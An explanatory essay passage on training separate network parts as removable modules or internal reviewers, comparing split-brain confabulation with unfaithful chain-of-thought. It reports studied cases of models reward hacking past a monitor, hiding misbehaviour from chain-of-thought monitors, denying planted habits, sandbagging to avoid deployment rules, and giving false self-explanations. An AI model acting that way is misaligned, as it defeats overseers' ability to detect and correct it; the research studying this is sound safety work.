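GRAFT was tested on a model with 8 billion parameters, which had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The model could pass in several ways without solving the puzzle. The monitor caught one kind of cheating every time and missed the others completely.

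| Model | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Lower reward for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The model trained with the reward penalty stopped cheating in the way the monitor could detect but began cheating in another way, so the monitor found no cheating at all. GRAFT's model hardly cheated, and when cheating was impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The version without routing solved about as many puzzles, so routing explains the lack of cheating but not the improvement in puzzle solving.

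However, this experiment mostly tested whether GRAFT could remove cheating that the monitor could detect, and hardly tested the kinds it could not. Before the researchers removed the second adapter, the model used the detectable kind in up to 38% of answers, and the other kinds never became common. When one way of cheating already works, training puts little pressure on a model to find another.

Experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative, because in some of them the model kept cheating in undetectable ways throughout training. Across six simple tasks, the model cheated less with GRAFT than with any other method tested, though it often did the intended task less well than when trained with a penalty. But in one task, when the researchers swapped which forms of cheating the monitor could and could not detect, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. Evidently,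 what the adapter learned from one form did not extend to the other.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of worked coding tasks, about half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks. The same design without routing cheated on roughly 80%, and even a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30%. The result is striking, but it comes from only one training run per method. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear.

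Simpler methods can sometimes work as well as GRAFT. One is to include an instruction to cheat in the model's prompts during training and remove it afterwards. The best such instruction worked about as well as GRAFT in a variant of the arithmetic test where only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

### Moving knowledge that is already there

Selective masking has to begin before the model learns the knowledge in question, but developers usually have a finished model with that knowledge already spread throughout it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried in October to gather the knowledge into one place and then remove it.

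The researchers worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every layer by copying the ones that the router picked much more often for text on a hazardous subject than for general text, and they weakened the originals. In further training, the hazardous text updated only the new experts, while the general text updated only the old ones and ran with the new ones switched off. The router learned to send each kind of text to the right group.

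The researchers then removed the new experts. Some hazardous knowledge remained elsewhere in the model, so they also applied a light version of RMU to the rest of it. The next table shows how one model, Intern-S2, scored on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology at each stage. The original model scored 83.4%, and guessing would give 25%.

| State of the other parameters | New experts attached | New experts removed |
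|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After the clean-up | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Removing the new experts alone lowered the score by 15 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely lowered it, so the new ones did hold relevant knowledge. But the rest of the model could still score 64.3% without them. After the clean-up disabled most of the knowledge in the rest of the model, the new experts could bring the score back to 61.9%. Apparently, training had copied the knowledge as much as moved it, so much of it existed in both places and, as with self-repair, removing one source could reveal the other.

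The removal was also only partly permanent. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and removed the experts again. Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, and that of a second model, Qwen3.5, rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. Models treated with RMU alone returned to much higher scores, 82.0% and 78.3%.

These figures apply to further training by a developer who still has the new experts, which can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training revives. Someone who fine-tunes the public model does not have those experts and might recover more of that knowledge.

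### Does unlabelled knowledge settle in the right part?

Cloud and colleagues proposed that gradient routing works on unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones, through an effect they call absorption. Without this effect, it would be little better than filtering. Training on labelled examples first creates useful features in the assigned part of the network. These features then help to predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error and weakens the training signal that would lead the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

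Suppose a kept weight k and a removable weight r add up to a prediction, and the right answer is 10. When an example trains both weights, they receive the same gradient and so rise by equal amounts. If both start at 0, each ends at 5, and removing r leaves half the knowledge in k. If labelled examples have already raised r to 8, only 2 remains to be learned, so each weight rises by 1 and removing r leaves only 1 in k. With an imperfect filter instead, there is no r, and k learns the full 10 from the examples the filter misses.

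This example works only because r leaves less to learn, since nothing in it steers the learning towards r. Ward and colleagues call this "inoculation" and reserve "absorption" for a stronger effect, in which the removable part also takes a larger share of each update. The original account of absorption, by Cloud and colleagues, relies mainly on the smaller errors, so the two teams use the word differently.

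There is good evidence that unlabelled knowledge ends up mostly in the assigned part, whatever the mechanism. One sign is the low leakage in the bilingual models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found another when they removed the labels from half of their training data. After they removed the assigned part, their model did as well on the specialist subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% when they used filtering instead. Much of that 60% probably reflects general skill with language, which every version of the model has.

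Another example is less convincing evidence of absorption. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This might be absorption, but a language model represents related words in similar ways anyway, so a number associated with California is likely to be associated with Oregon too.

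Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by measuring how strongly each part would be updated if nothing were masked. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable part than English text, which they take as confirmation of absorption. That conclusion is too strong, because the kept part received updates of similar size from both languages, and a boundary depends on the kept part not learning Spanish. They suggest that the direction of the updates may matter more than their size, but they did not test this. The measurements also came from a model trained with perfect labels, so they show what a finished boundary does but can't explain how one forms when labels are missing.

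Ward and colleagues found no strong separation when they made similar measurements in exploratory experiments, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. But one of their comparisons suggests that inoculation is not the whole explanation. They trained an adapter only on labelled cheating, froze it, and then trained a second adapter on everything else. The frozen adapter could reduce errors on unlabelled cheating but could not learn from it. GRAFT, whose adapter keeps learning, did better than this setup. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also say that nobody has yet directly investigated whether absorption explains their result.

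The mechanism matters to developers because it determines when the effect will fail. If the effect requires labelled examples to make the unlabelled ones easier to predict, a monitor that catches only one form of misbehaviour will help with other forms only if they are similar enough. GRAFT's model kept cheating 60% of the time in one small task, which suggests that they may not be.

### A part nobody means to keep

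In all these experiments, the developers know where the boundary is because they put it there. The part they keep also works alone, as long as it has been trained that way. Selective masking does this by switching off the removable part during training on safe text. GRAFT does it with extra training in which only the adapter for wanted behaviour is on. When Ward and colleagues left out this extra training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small tasks.

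The removable part usually lacks this independence. One attention head and 64 neurons in each layer can do nothing without the rest of the network. Even before anything was removed, the Wikipedia model was bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser boundary cut this to 30% but made removal less effective, with a penalty afterwards of 88% instead of 99%. The two modules in the grid experiment are more like hemispheres, because each sees the whole grid and can choose a move by itself.

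Gradient routing also does not change the forward pass, so the two sides can still communicate until one is removed. The leakage measured in these studies is knowledge that the kept part acquired in training, not the signals that pass between the parts while the model is running. An actor and a reviewer with almost no leakage of this kind could therefore still influence each other on every token.

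The division of roles is also wrong for oversight, since the removable part holds knowledge of biology or a habit of cheating, and developers discard it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in such a part could indicate that a model is using a restricted capability. That might work for biology, but GRAFT's second adapter would be a less reliable signal because it also learns from every honest answer that the monitor doesn't flag.

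Gradient routing could in principle train one part of a network to review the model's answers. Cloud and colleagues can route what a model learns from single words, so a developer could send what it learns from writing answers to one part and what it learns from writing verdicts to another. None of these teams has tried this. Dietz and colleagues, by contrast, keep their extra adapter and use it to review the model's answers.

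## When one part explains what another part did

A reviewer that explains the actor's behaviour is useful only if its explanations are true. Split-brain patients give some reason to worry that they could be false. In these patients the left hemisphere, which does the talking, has no information about why the right hemisphere chose an action, yet it sometimes gives a fluent reason for it.

### The claw, the snow and the shovel

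The best-known example comes from an experiment that Gazzaniga ran with Joseph LeDoux in the late 1970s and later described in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). They showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. The patient then pointed with each hand to the picture that best matched what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.

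Then they asked him why. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that he began his reply with "Oh, that's simple" and explained that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

| Stage | Left hemisphere (speaks) | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures appear | Receives the claw | Receives the snow scene |
| The hands point | Directs the right hand to the chicken | Directs the left hand to the shovel |
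| Both choices are in view | Has the claw, the chicken and the shovel, but no snow | Has the snow, which explains the shovel |
| The experimenter asks why | Supplies a reason for both choices | Cannot answer aloud |

His reason for the chicken was correct, but he made up the one for the shovel. The invented reason was sensible because it fitted everything the left hemisphere had received, but the accurate answer would have been "I don't know".

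A spoken explanation can also follow a written command. An experimenter flashes the word "walk" to the right hemisphere, and the patient gets up and walks. The left hemisphere then has evidence that the body is moving, but no information about the command. In the version in Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, the patient says he is going into the house to get a Coke.

Few patients could take this second test, because the right hemisphere has to understand the word. Gazzaniga wrote in 1998 that his first three patients had been unusual in this respect and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga's *A Divided Mind* describes PS, the patient who spelled his name with Scrabble letters, as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres. The shovel experiment used only pictures, so it depends less on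 the right hemisphere's language ability.

Bekir and colleagues report a more recent case, which they call an anecdotal observation. TJ tried to copy block patterns with her right hand, which the left hemisphere controls. She could not even arrange four blocks in a square and kept making a three-by-one shape. After some effort, she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built most of the patterns quickly.

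The researchers suggest that TJ was rationalising her difficulty. But her case differs from the shovel experiment because her left hemisphere was explaining its own failure, not something the right hemisphere had done. Her guess was also close, since a hemisphere that is poor at spatial patterns might well experience this as trouble seeing.

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux attributed such answers to a process in the left hemisphere that they named the interpreter. According to Gazzaniga, it constantly looks for reasons for events, even when there are none. He thinks everyone has one, and that its stories may be why people feel like a single self although their brains consist of many specialised modules. In most people the hemispheres exchange enough information that the interpreter's guesswork goes unnoticed, but it becomes visible after callosotomy.

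Some of the evidence does not depend on what patients say. George Wolford had people guess whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so someone who always chose the top would be right 80% of the time. People looked for a pattern instead and were right only 68% of the time. That is the score we would expect from someone who chose the top on a random 80% of trials:

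0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When split-brain patients guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen, and it appears more often at the top, the right hemisphere settles on guessing the top, as a rat does. The left hemisphere keeps searching for a pattern, and patients always have a theory when asked to explain their guesses. In memory tests, the left hemisphere also reported many things that had not happened, while the right was more accurate.

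People with an intact callosum can also explain choices they never made. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked for a reason. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. They worded these reasons much like their reasons for real choices.

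However, such explanations are not always entirely invented. In a 2021 version of the experiment, people's reports drew on both brain activity related to the decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. This supports Gazzaniga's claim that ordinary people fill gaps in their self-knowledge, but it does not show that a single process in the left hemisphere fills them.

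The theory has other weaknesses. The *Scientific American* article doesn't report how often patients invent a reason and how often they admit they have none. Nearly everything a split-brain patient says comes from the left hemisphere, so it would be hard to tell if the right hemisphere also made up explanations. The guessing and memory tests only partly answer this objection, because looking for patterns is different from explaining one's own actions.

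Results like those of Pinto and colleagues also make it risky to assume that the speaking hemisphere has no information about what the other one received. But shared information probably doesn't explain the patient's answer in the shovel case. If the left hemisphere had received information about the snow, the patient would have had an easier reason to give for choosing the shovel.

*Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 account of consciousness, instead treats the interpreter as an effect of disconnection. On this view, the left hemisphere has lost access to resources in the right that normally keep its judgements in touch with reality. If that is correct, we can infer less about healthy people from a patient's confabulations (false explanations that the speaker believes) than Gazzaniga supposed.

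### From patients to language models

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text is often a poor guide to the computation behind the answer. An appendix compares the chain of thought with the interpreter, because both may turn many parallel processes into one orderly story. The paper calls this analogy speculative and warns against treating models as human.

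Kristina Šekrst makes the comparison more firmly in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. Suppose a hint in the prompt causes a model's answer, but the chain of thought gives a clean derivation that never mentions it. Šekrst considers this structurally analogous to one hemisphere acting while the other narrates. Her main subject is consciousness, which some theories tie to an inner narrator without full access to the processes it describes. She does not claim that language models are conscious.

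In her paper with Barbara Geld, the shovel is only one of several precedents for unreliable self-reports, and the two philosophers stress that human introspection works by a different mechanism from the tool they discuss. All three works use the split brain as an illustration, and whether it is a good one depends on what researchers have found inside models.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answered simple questions. They first trained a substitute network, whose parts people could inspect, to imitate the model. They then drew a graph of which internal features contributed to which others. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept.

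Such a graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included an intermediate feature for Texas. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the original model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

For the sum 36 + 59, the tracing revealed features that worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Other features carried out calculations. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Barez and colleagues point out that this account left out the lookup table.

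The school method also gives 95, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The patient's story about the chicken shed was similarly convincing because it agreed with everything in view. However, the evidence from tracing covers only one kind of problem in one old model, and the tracing is only as accurate as the substitute network's imitation of that model.

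Other researchers plant a cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In one 2025 study, they put an answer in the prompt and asked models to justify their choices. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Critics warn that this test can exaggerate how inaccurate these explanations are, because a chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly.

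One traced example shows what the omission can hide. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that included the value 0.8. Tracing showed that it had found this value by working backwards from the 4.

### A tool that promised relief

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves change when only the wording around them changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data that would pass a program's check. The task was impossible because the program rejected every submission and named a new requirement each time. With every action, the model also had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

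In one condition, the models could use a tool described as clearing their internal state and returning them to a neutral baseline. The tool did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models, and no effect on Claude's ratings.

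The promise of relief in the tool's description alone lowered ratings by 1.29 points when Szeider made the returned message neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite instructions to ignore such language and rate only their progress. The models had no progress to rate because all 200 runs in the study failed.

The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how a task is going. It is less clear that they are false reports of an internal state, because Szeider held the task fixed but not the models' activations. Reading a message about relief changes those activations, perhaps including whatever the rating depends on. Szeider accepts both interpretations. Choosing between them would require measuring the internal state separately and comparing it with the rating.

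### Training that reaches the written reasoning

Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Baker and colleagues made models' rewards depend partly on a monitor that read their chains of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. An overseer who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the misbehaviour had stopped.

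Training that rewards only a model's final answers may also change its written reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites a warning by Korbak and colleagues (2025) that this can happen because the reasoning and the answers come partly from the same parameters.

The models in the monitor experiment had learned to leave out something that affected what they did, whereas the patient with the shovel had no incentive to hide the snow scene, and his left hemisphere had nothing to hide. Learned omission is a worse problem for an overseer than ignorance, because the omissions increase when the overseer punishes bad news.

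### Reports that turn out to be right

Some self-reports are accurate. In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected anything. Some models detected the addition and named the concept, even though nothing in the prompt revealed it.

The models also confidently named concepts that nobody had added. Lindsey concluded that we cannot tell a genuine report from an invented one through conversation alone. He could tell them apart in his experiment only because he knew which concepts he had added.

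Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did better than stronger models trained on the same record of that behaviour. If the record were the only source of information, the stronger models should have had the advantage, so the result suggests that models have some private access to information about themselves. As the evidence on sampling temperature showed, this access does not extend to everything about a model.

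In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way for a copy of a model to describe the original model's activations. The copy receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. A second copy rebuilds the vector from these phrases, and training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt vector is close to the original one. In three Claude models, the descriptions preserved about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

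The researchers tested one description by using it to change the model's behaviour. At the end of the first line of a couplet the model was writing, the description mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activity. The second line then ended with "mouse" about half the time, so the description evidently reflected something that influenced the poem.

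Šekrst and Geld accept this result but object to calling such descriptions explanations. In their example, a description states that a pattern responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the vector, the second could be false without lowering the copy's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the text from the descriptions and found that removing true claims hurt rebuilding more than removing false ones, but false claims on a related subject also helped. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

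The objection is convincing, and it also applies to the shovel example. The patient's story about the shed gave the wrong reason for his left hand's choice, but an observer could still use it to identify which picture the hand had chosen. A reviewer's reports therefore need separate checks on whether they identify the right event and whether they give the right cause.

A chain of thought has an advantage over all of these reports, because it can be part of the computation. The patient explained his choice after he had made it. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses that text as input, and on a hard problem it may be unable to reach the answer without it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the text can reveal a plan to misbehave. They also cite evidence that training for reasoning makes models more likely to disclose what influenced them. In one study,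 DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training.

### Nothing has been cut

The patient could not have given the right reason for choosing the shovel, however honest he was, because surgery had stopped the information from reaching his left hemisphere. Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream and attention were intact, so some trace of how it added 36 and 59 may have been available when it wrote its explanation. Its false account must have another cause, and there are several candidates.

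Models learn from text in which people who explain a sum usually describe carrying the 1, so a model is most likely to give that explanation, whatever method it used. Reward also shapes explanations. If people or automatic graders favour explanations that look careful, training will produce more of them, and penalising admissions will make admissions less frequent.

The form of an explanation may also make it incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that a transformer can pursue several routes to an answer at once, while a written account presents one step after another. A model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the square root of 144. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from one chain of thought, the model still answered 12. An account of only one route would be incomplete even if no connection between the model's parts were missing.

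A model may explain its computation correctly without having inspected it. For the Dallas question, it could write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, which would match the traced features. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst argues that nothing in the model reads those features to write the explanation. The same training produced both the features and the explanation, and they happen to agree on easy questions.

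Models are sometimes in a position closer to the patient's, where the information is missing. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a language model chose settings for a compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions. The model could see only indirect measurements of the hardware. Its choices succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. When it tuned the training of a neural network and could see the errors directly, its explanations matched 90% of the time, although only 60% of its choices succeeded. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the model was explaining outside systems rather than itself.

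The remedy depends on the cause. Only a new source of information could have helped the patient. If a model has the information but has learned to give the usual human explanation, further training might help. Developers could plant influences on the model's behaviour that people would not normally mention, train the model to report them, and test it on kinds of influence absent from the training. Success would suggest that the model already had access to the information, but failure would be harder to interpret. Earlier attempts to train models to give faithful explanations have only partly succeeded.

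Most false explanations by models are therefore better compared to the person who defended choosing a face they had rejected than to a split-brain patient. That person's corpus callosum was intact, and the mistake came from how people construct reasons. Split-brain cases still show that a fluent explanation can come from a part with no access to the cause. But adding a connection between an actor and a reviewer, the repair those cases suggest, would not help much if training still rewarded the reviewer for sounding plausible.

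### Relying on the part that talks

Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and it classed 21.7% as making claims that depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 of 35. These figures are probably too high, because a person who independently labelled 100 of the papers disagreed about 10 that GPT-4o had counted. If that rate held for the whole set, the overall figure would be nearer 12%, unless GPT-4o had also missed some.

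An overseer should give much more weight to an admission than to silence. A model that writes "I will copy the answer from the test file" has given the overseer something specific to check. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 answers and mentions it a quarter of the time, about the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. It will mention 50 shortcuts and leave out 150. Those 150 are among the 950 answers with no admission, so silence lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to about 16%.

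The experiments that exposed false explanations all relied on evidence other than the explanation itself. Gazzaniga knew which pictures he had shown, the researchers in the face study had a record of each choice, and Anthropic could alter a feature and watch the answer change. An overseer needs similar evidence from logs of what the model did, planted causes, and interventions that would reveal a false explanation. A separately trained reviewer needs the same checks, because it can also learn to give reasons that people find convincing.

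## An actor and a reviewer in the same weights

In Split Personality Training, which Dietz and colleagues published in February 2026, the actor is the ordinary model and the reviewer is the same model with an adapter switched on. A review takes four steps:

1. The model answers the user with the adapter off, exactly as it would if the reviewer did not exist.
2. Software replaces the marker that ends the answer with a special one, switches the adapter on and adds an instruction about what to look for, such as flattery.
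3. The model writes a review of the answer, followed by a verdict of "pass" or "fail".
4. Software deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the actor never reads it.

The adapter has to learn from example reviews, which are hard to write because nobody knows exactly why a model gave a particular answer. Dietz and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write tasks with two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour. If a user wanted feedback on an essay, for instance, the second set might tell the model not to upset anyone. Claude then wrote the reviews after comparing the answers given under both sets, so it could see whether the instructions had changed the answer. Someone reading a single answer could not see this. The examples covered 11 kinds of problem.

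### A model trained to keep a secret

Developers who use human feedback usually train a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. In an earlier study, researchers at Anthropic made up flaws in reward models, such as a preference for answers that give a country's population in brackets, and trained a language model to exploit these flaws and deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues used an open copy of this model, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3.

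Half the answers in the test showed one of the planted habits and half were clean, so a reviewer that passes everything scores 50% overall.

| Reviewer | Habits caught | Clean answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading only the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
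| Adapter, trained on the test model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked adapter, ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked adapter, test model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported its score with the best of two to four review instructions. Changing the instruction moved some scores by as much as 9 percentage points. The gap between 72.2% and 96.0% is too large to explain this way, but the gap between the two masked versions could easily be due to chance.

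The even split also makes the reviewer's flags look more reliable than they would be if bad answers were rare. In a batch of 10,000 answers where only 1 in 100 showed a planted habit, the best adapter would flag about 97 of the 100 bad answers and about 465 clean ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. The flags may still be useful for choosing which answers a person should read, but they would be a poor basis for blocking answers automatically.

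### Rereading with the adapter on

The masked versions were meant to give the reviewer better access to the actor. For each token, an attention layer stores a key, which later tokens match against their queries, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. The masked versions keep the adapter off for everything before the special marker, so the reviewer attends to the same keys and values that the actor produced.

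In the unmasked versions, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, so a slightly different network computes the keys, the values and all other internal states from the same text. The reviewer that scored 96.0% therefore uses these recomputed states, not the actor's original ones. Dietz and colleagues did not measure how closely the two resemble each other.

Surprisingly, the reconstruction works better. Masking may make reviewing harder to learn, because training can change what the reviewer searches for but not how the answer is stored. Another possible reason is that the unmasked reviewer can look for problems at every word as it rereads, while the masked one can't start until the answer ends. In both cases, the original states could still contain useful information. A third possibility is that the text and the shared parameters already contain nearly everything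 the reviewer uses, so the original states add little.

Some of the gap may also come from differences in the reviewers' thresholds for failing an answer. One masked version caught as many planted habits as the best unmasked one but wrongly failed 22% of clean answers. The other masked version was more lenient and missed 22% of the habits. Dietz and colleagues also found reviews in which the reviewer correctly described a planted habit but argued that it was legitimate in that case and passed the answer.

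Experimenters could test whether a masked reviewer relies on the answer's text or on the actor's internal states. They would keep the text the same but replace the actor's keys and values with those that ordinary Llama computes from it. If the verdicts stayed the same, the reviewer would be relying on the text. Dietz and colleagues suggest a hybrid design that would leave the actor's states unchanged and reserve a few extra neurons for the reviewer's own rereading, but they haven't built it.

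### What an outsider can learn to spot

Unlike the reviewer, the outside model that scored 72.2% had never learned the planted habits and had no training as a reviewer. A fair comparison would give an outside model the same reviewer training.

In *Ablating Split Personality Training*, a member of the team later trained an adapter on ordinary Llama, which had no secret to reveal. It did as well on held-out examples as an adapter trained on the test model, and both caught roughly 95% to 98% of the planted habits. A trained reviewer can evidently flag an irrelevant population figure without any information about the fictional flaw. Most of the improvement over 72.2% therefore seems to come from learning to review.

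Other parts of the method were also unnecessary. An ordinary follow-up question from the user worked at least as well as the special marker and the idea of a second personality. The adapter was also about as accurate when it learned to give only a verdict, with no written review.

But the two adapters wrote different reviews. The insider, the adapter in the test model, sometimes named the invented research behind the planted habits. It mentioned "reward" in 10.8% of its reviews, compared with 0.5% for the outsider. The outsider's reviews described the same behaviour as padding or "specification gaming". The insider therefore had access to information that the outsider lacked, although it didn't need that information to reach the right verdict.

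That knowledge could come from the shared parameters, without any access to how the actor produced a particular answer. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it often listed its planted habits, such as asking for tips in German and paying excessive compliments in Chinese. The conversation contained no answer or other trace of the actor's work, so the model must have drawn on what training had stored in the parameters.

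In a separate experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much a reviewer relies on self-knowledge. They paired answers with the wrong background instructions, so that a neutral answer seemed to follow instructions inviting misbehaviour and vice versa. This lowered the accuracy of a reviewer in Google's Gemma model by 9.2 percentage points when it had trained on Gemma's answers and judged them, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on answers from another model, Qwen, and judged those. Gemma had not written Qwen's answers, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to superficial cues and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge. The subtraction assumes that superficial cues help equally with both models' answers, which nobody checked. Dietz and colleagues call the estimate approximate.

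### Reporting a habit without an answer to review

An auditor may want to know what a model has learned before anyone sees it misbehave. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter across hundreds of models, each with a known planted behaviour, to make each model describe that behaviour. The adapter could then be attached to models that weren't used in its training.

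With the adapter, a copy of the same secretive test model revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits over 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. But the model never stated the goal that linked the habits, which was to score well with reward models. This may be because the adapter was trained on models that each had only one behaviour to report.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argued in July that such an adapter transfers unreliably. They trained a new one for each model they wanted to audit, using the data that had given the model its behaviour. They found a direction for the behaviour by taking the average difference between the model's activity on that data and its activity on neutral prompts. They then trained the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answered general questions about itself.

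They tried this on seven planted behaviours and on one model with no planted behaviour. On average, the new adapters produced a correct description for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. False descriptions of other behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of all responses, which would still give an auditor a lot of false leads.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's main comparison was with Introspection Adapters, but an appendix contains a preliminary test of Split Personality Training. They trained a reviewer on the public data from Dietz and colleagues and added it to a model that switches to French when it sees a rare code word. An automatic judge counted the model's answer or the review as a correct description for 44 of 100 questions, but none of these descriptions mentioned French. The judge had too easily accepted general remarks in the reviews about hidden patterns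 of behaviour. The new adapter scored 90 out of 100, or 85 when the description had to mention French.

This result counts against the idea that a reviewer sharing the actor's parameters will find whatever is stored in them. It does not show that the reviewer is bad at reviewing answers, because the questions did not contain the code word and so the answers gave no sign of the hidden behaviour. The new adapter had also been built from examples of the behaviour, while the reviewer had learned only from general examples.

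Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that a reporting part can easily take on the behaviour it is meant to describe. When they skipped the adapter and added the French direction to the model's activity at high strength, 99.8% of its answers were in French, including one in which the model denied having any unusual characteristics. The adapter's training therefore includes a second direction, which separates describing a behaviour in English from performing it. With this second direction, 57.0% of the adapter's responses clearly described the behaviour, compared with 5.2% without it.

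### Confessions

OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same parameters, with no adapter, to produce both an answer and a report on it. The model answers as usual, and a system message then prompts it to report whether the answer met each of its objectives.

The actor and the reviewer are rewarded differently. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the original answer. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the cheat. If a false confession also fools its judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions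 more than half the time. The judge should often do so, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at detecting failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training and eventually admitted nearly all such failures. The same parameters had learned to cheat in the letter and report the cheating in the confession.

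In most of the newer tests, trained models became more likely to link a failure to its real cause. But confessions got worse by this measure when a model had deliberately answered badly to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well. In many of these confessions, the model admitted to wrong answers without giving its motive.

Like a masked reviewer, a confession can use the actor's original keys and values. Barak and colleagues don't yet know whether this access helps. They propose comparing how accurately a model reports faults in its own answers and in another model's answers. *Ablating Split Personality Training* makes a similar comparison with a trained outsider.

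### One-way access

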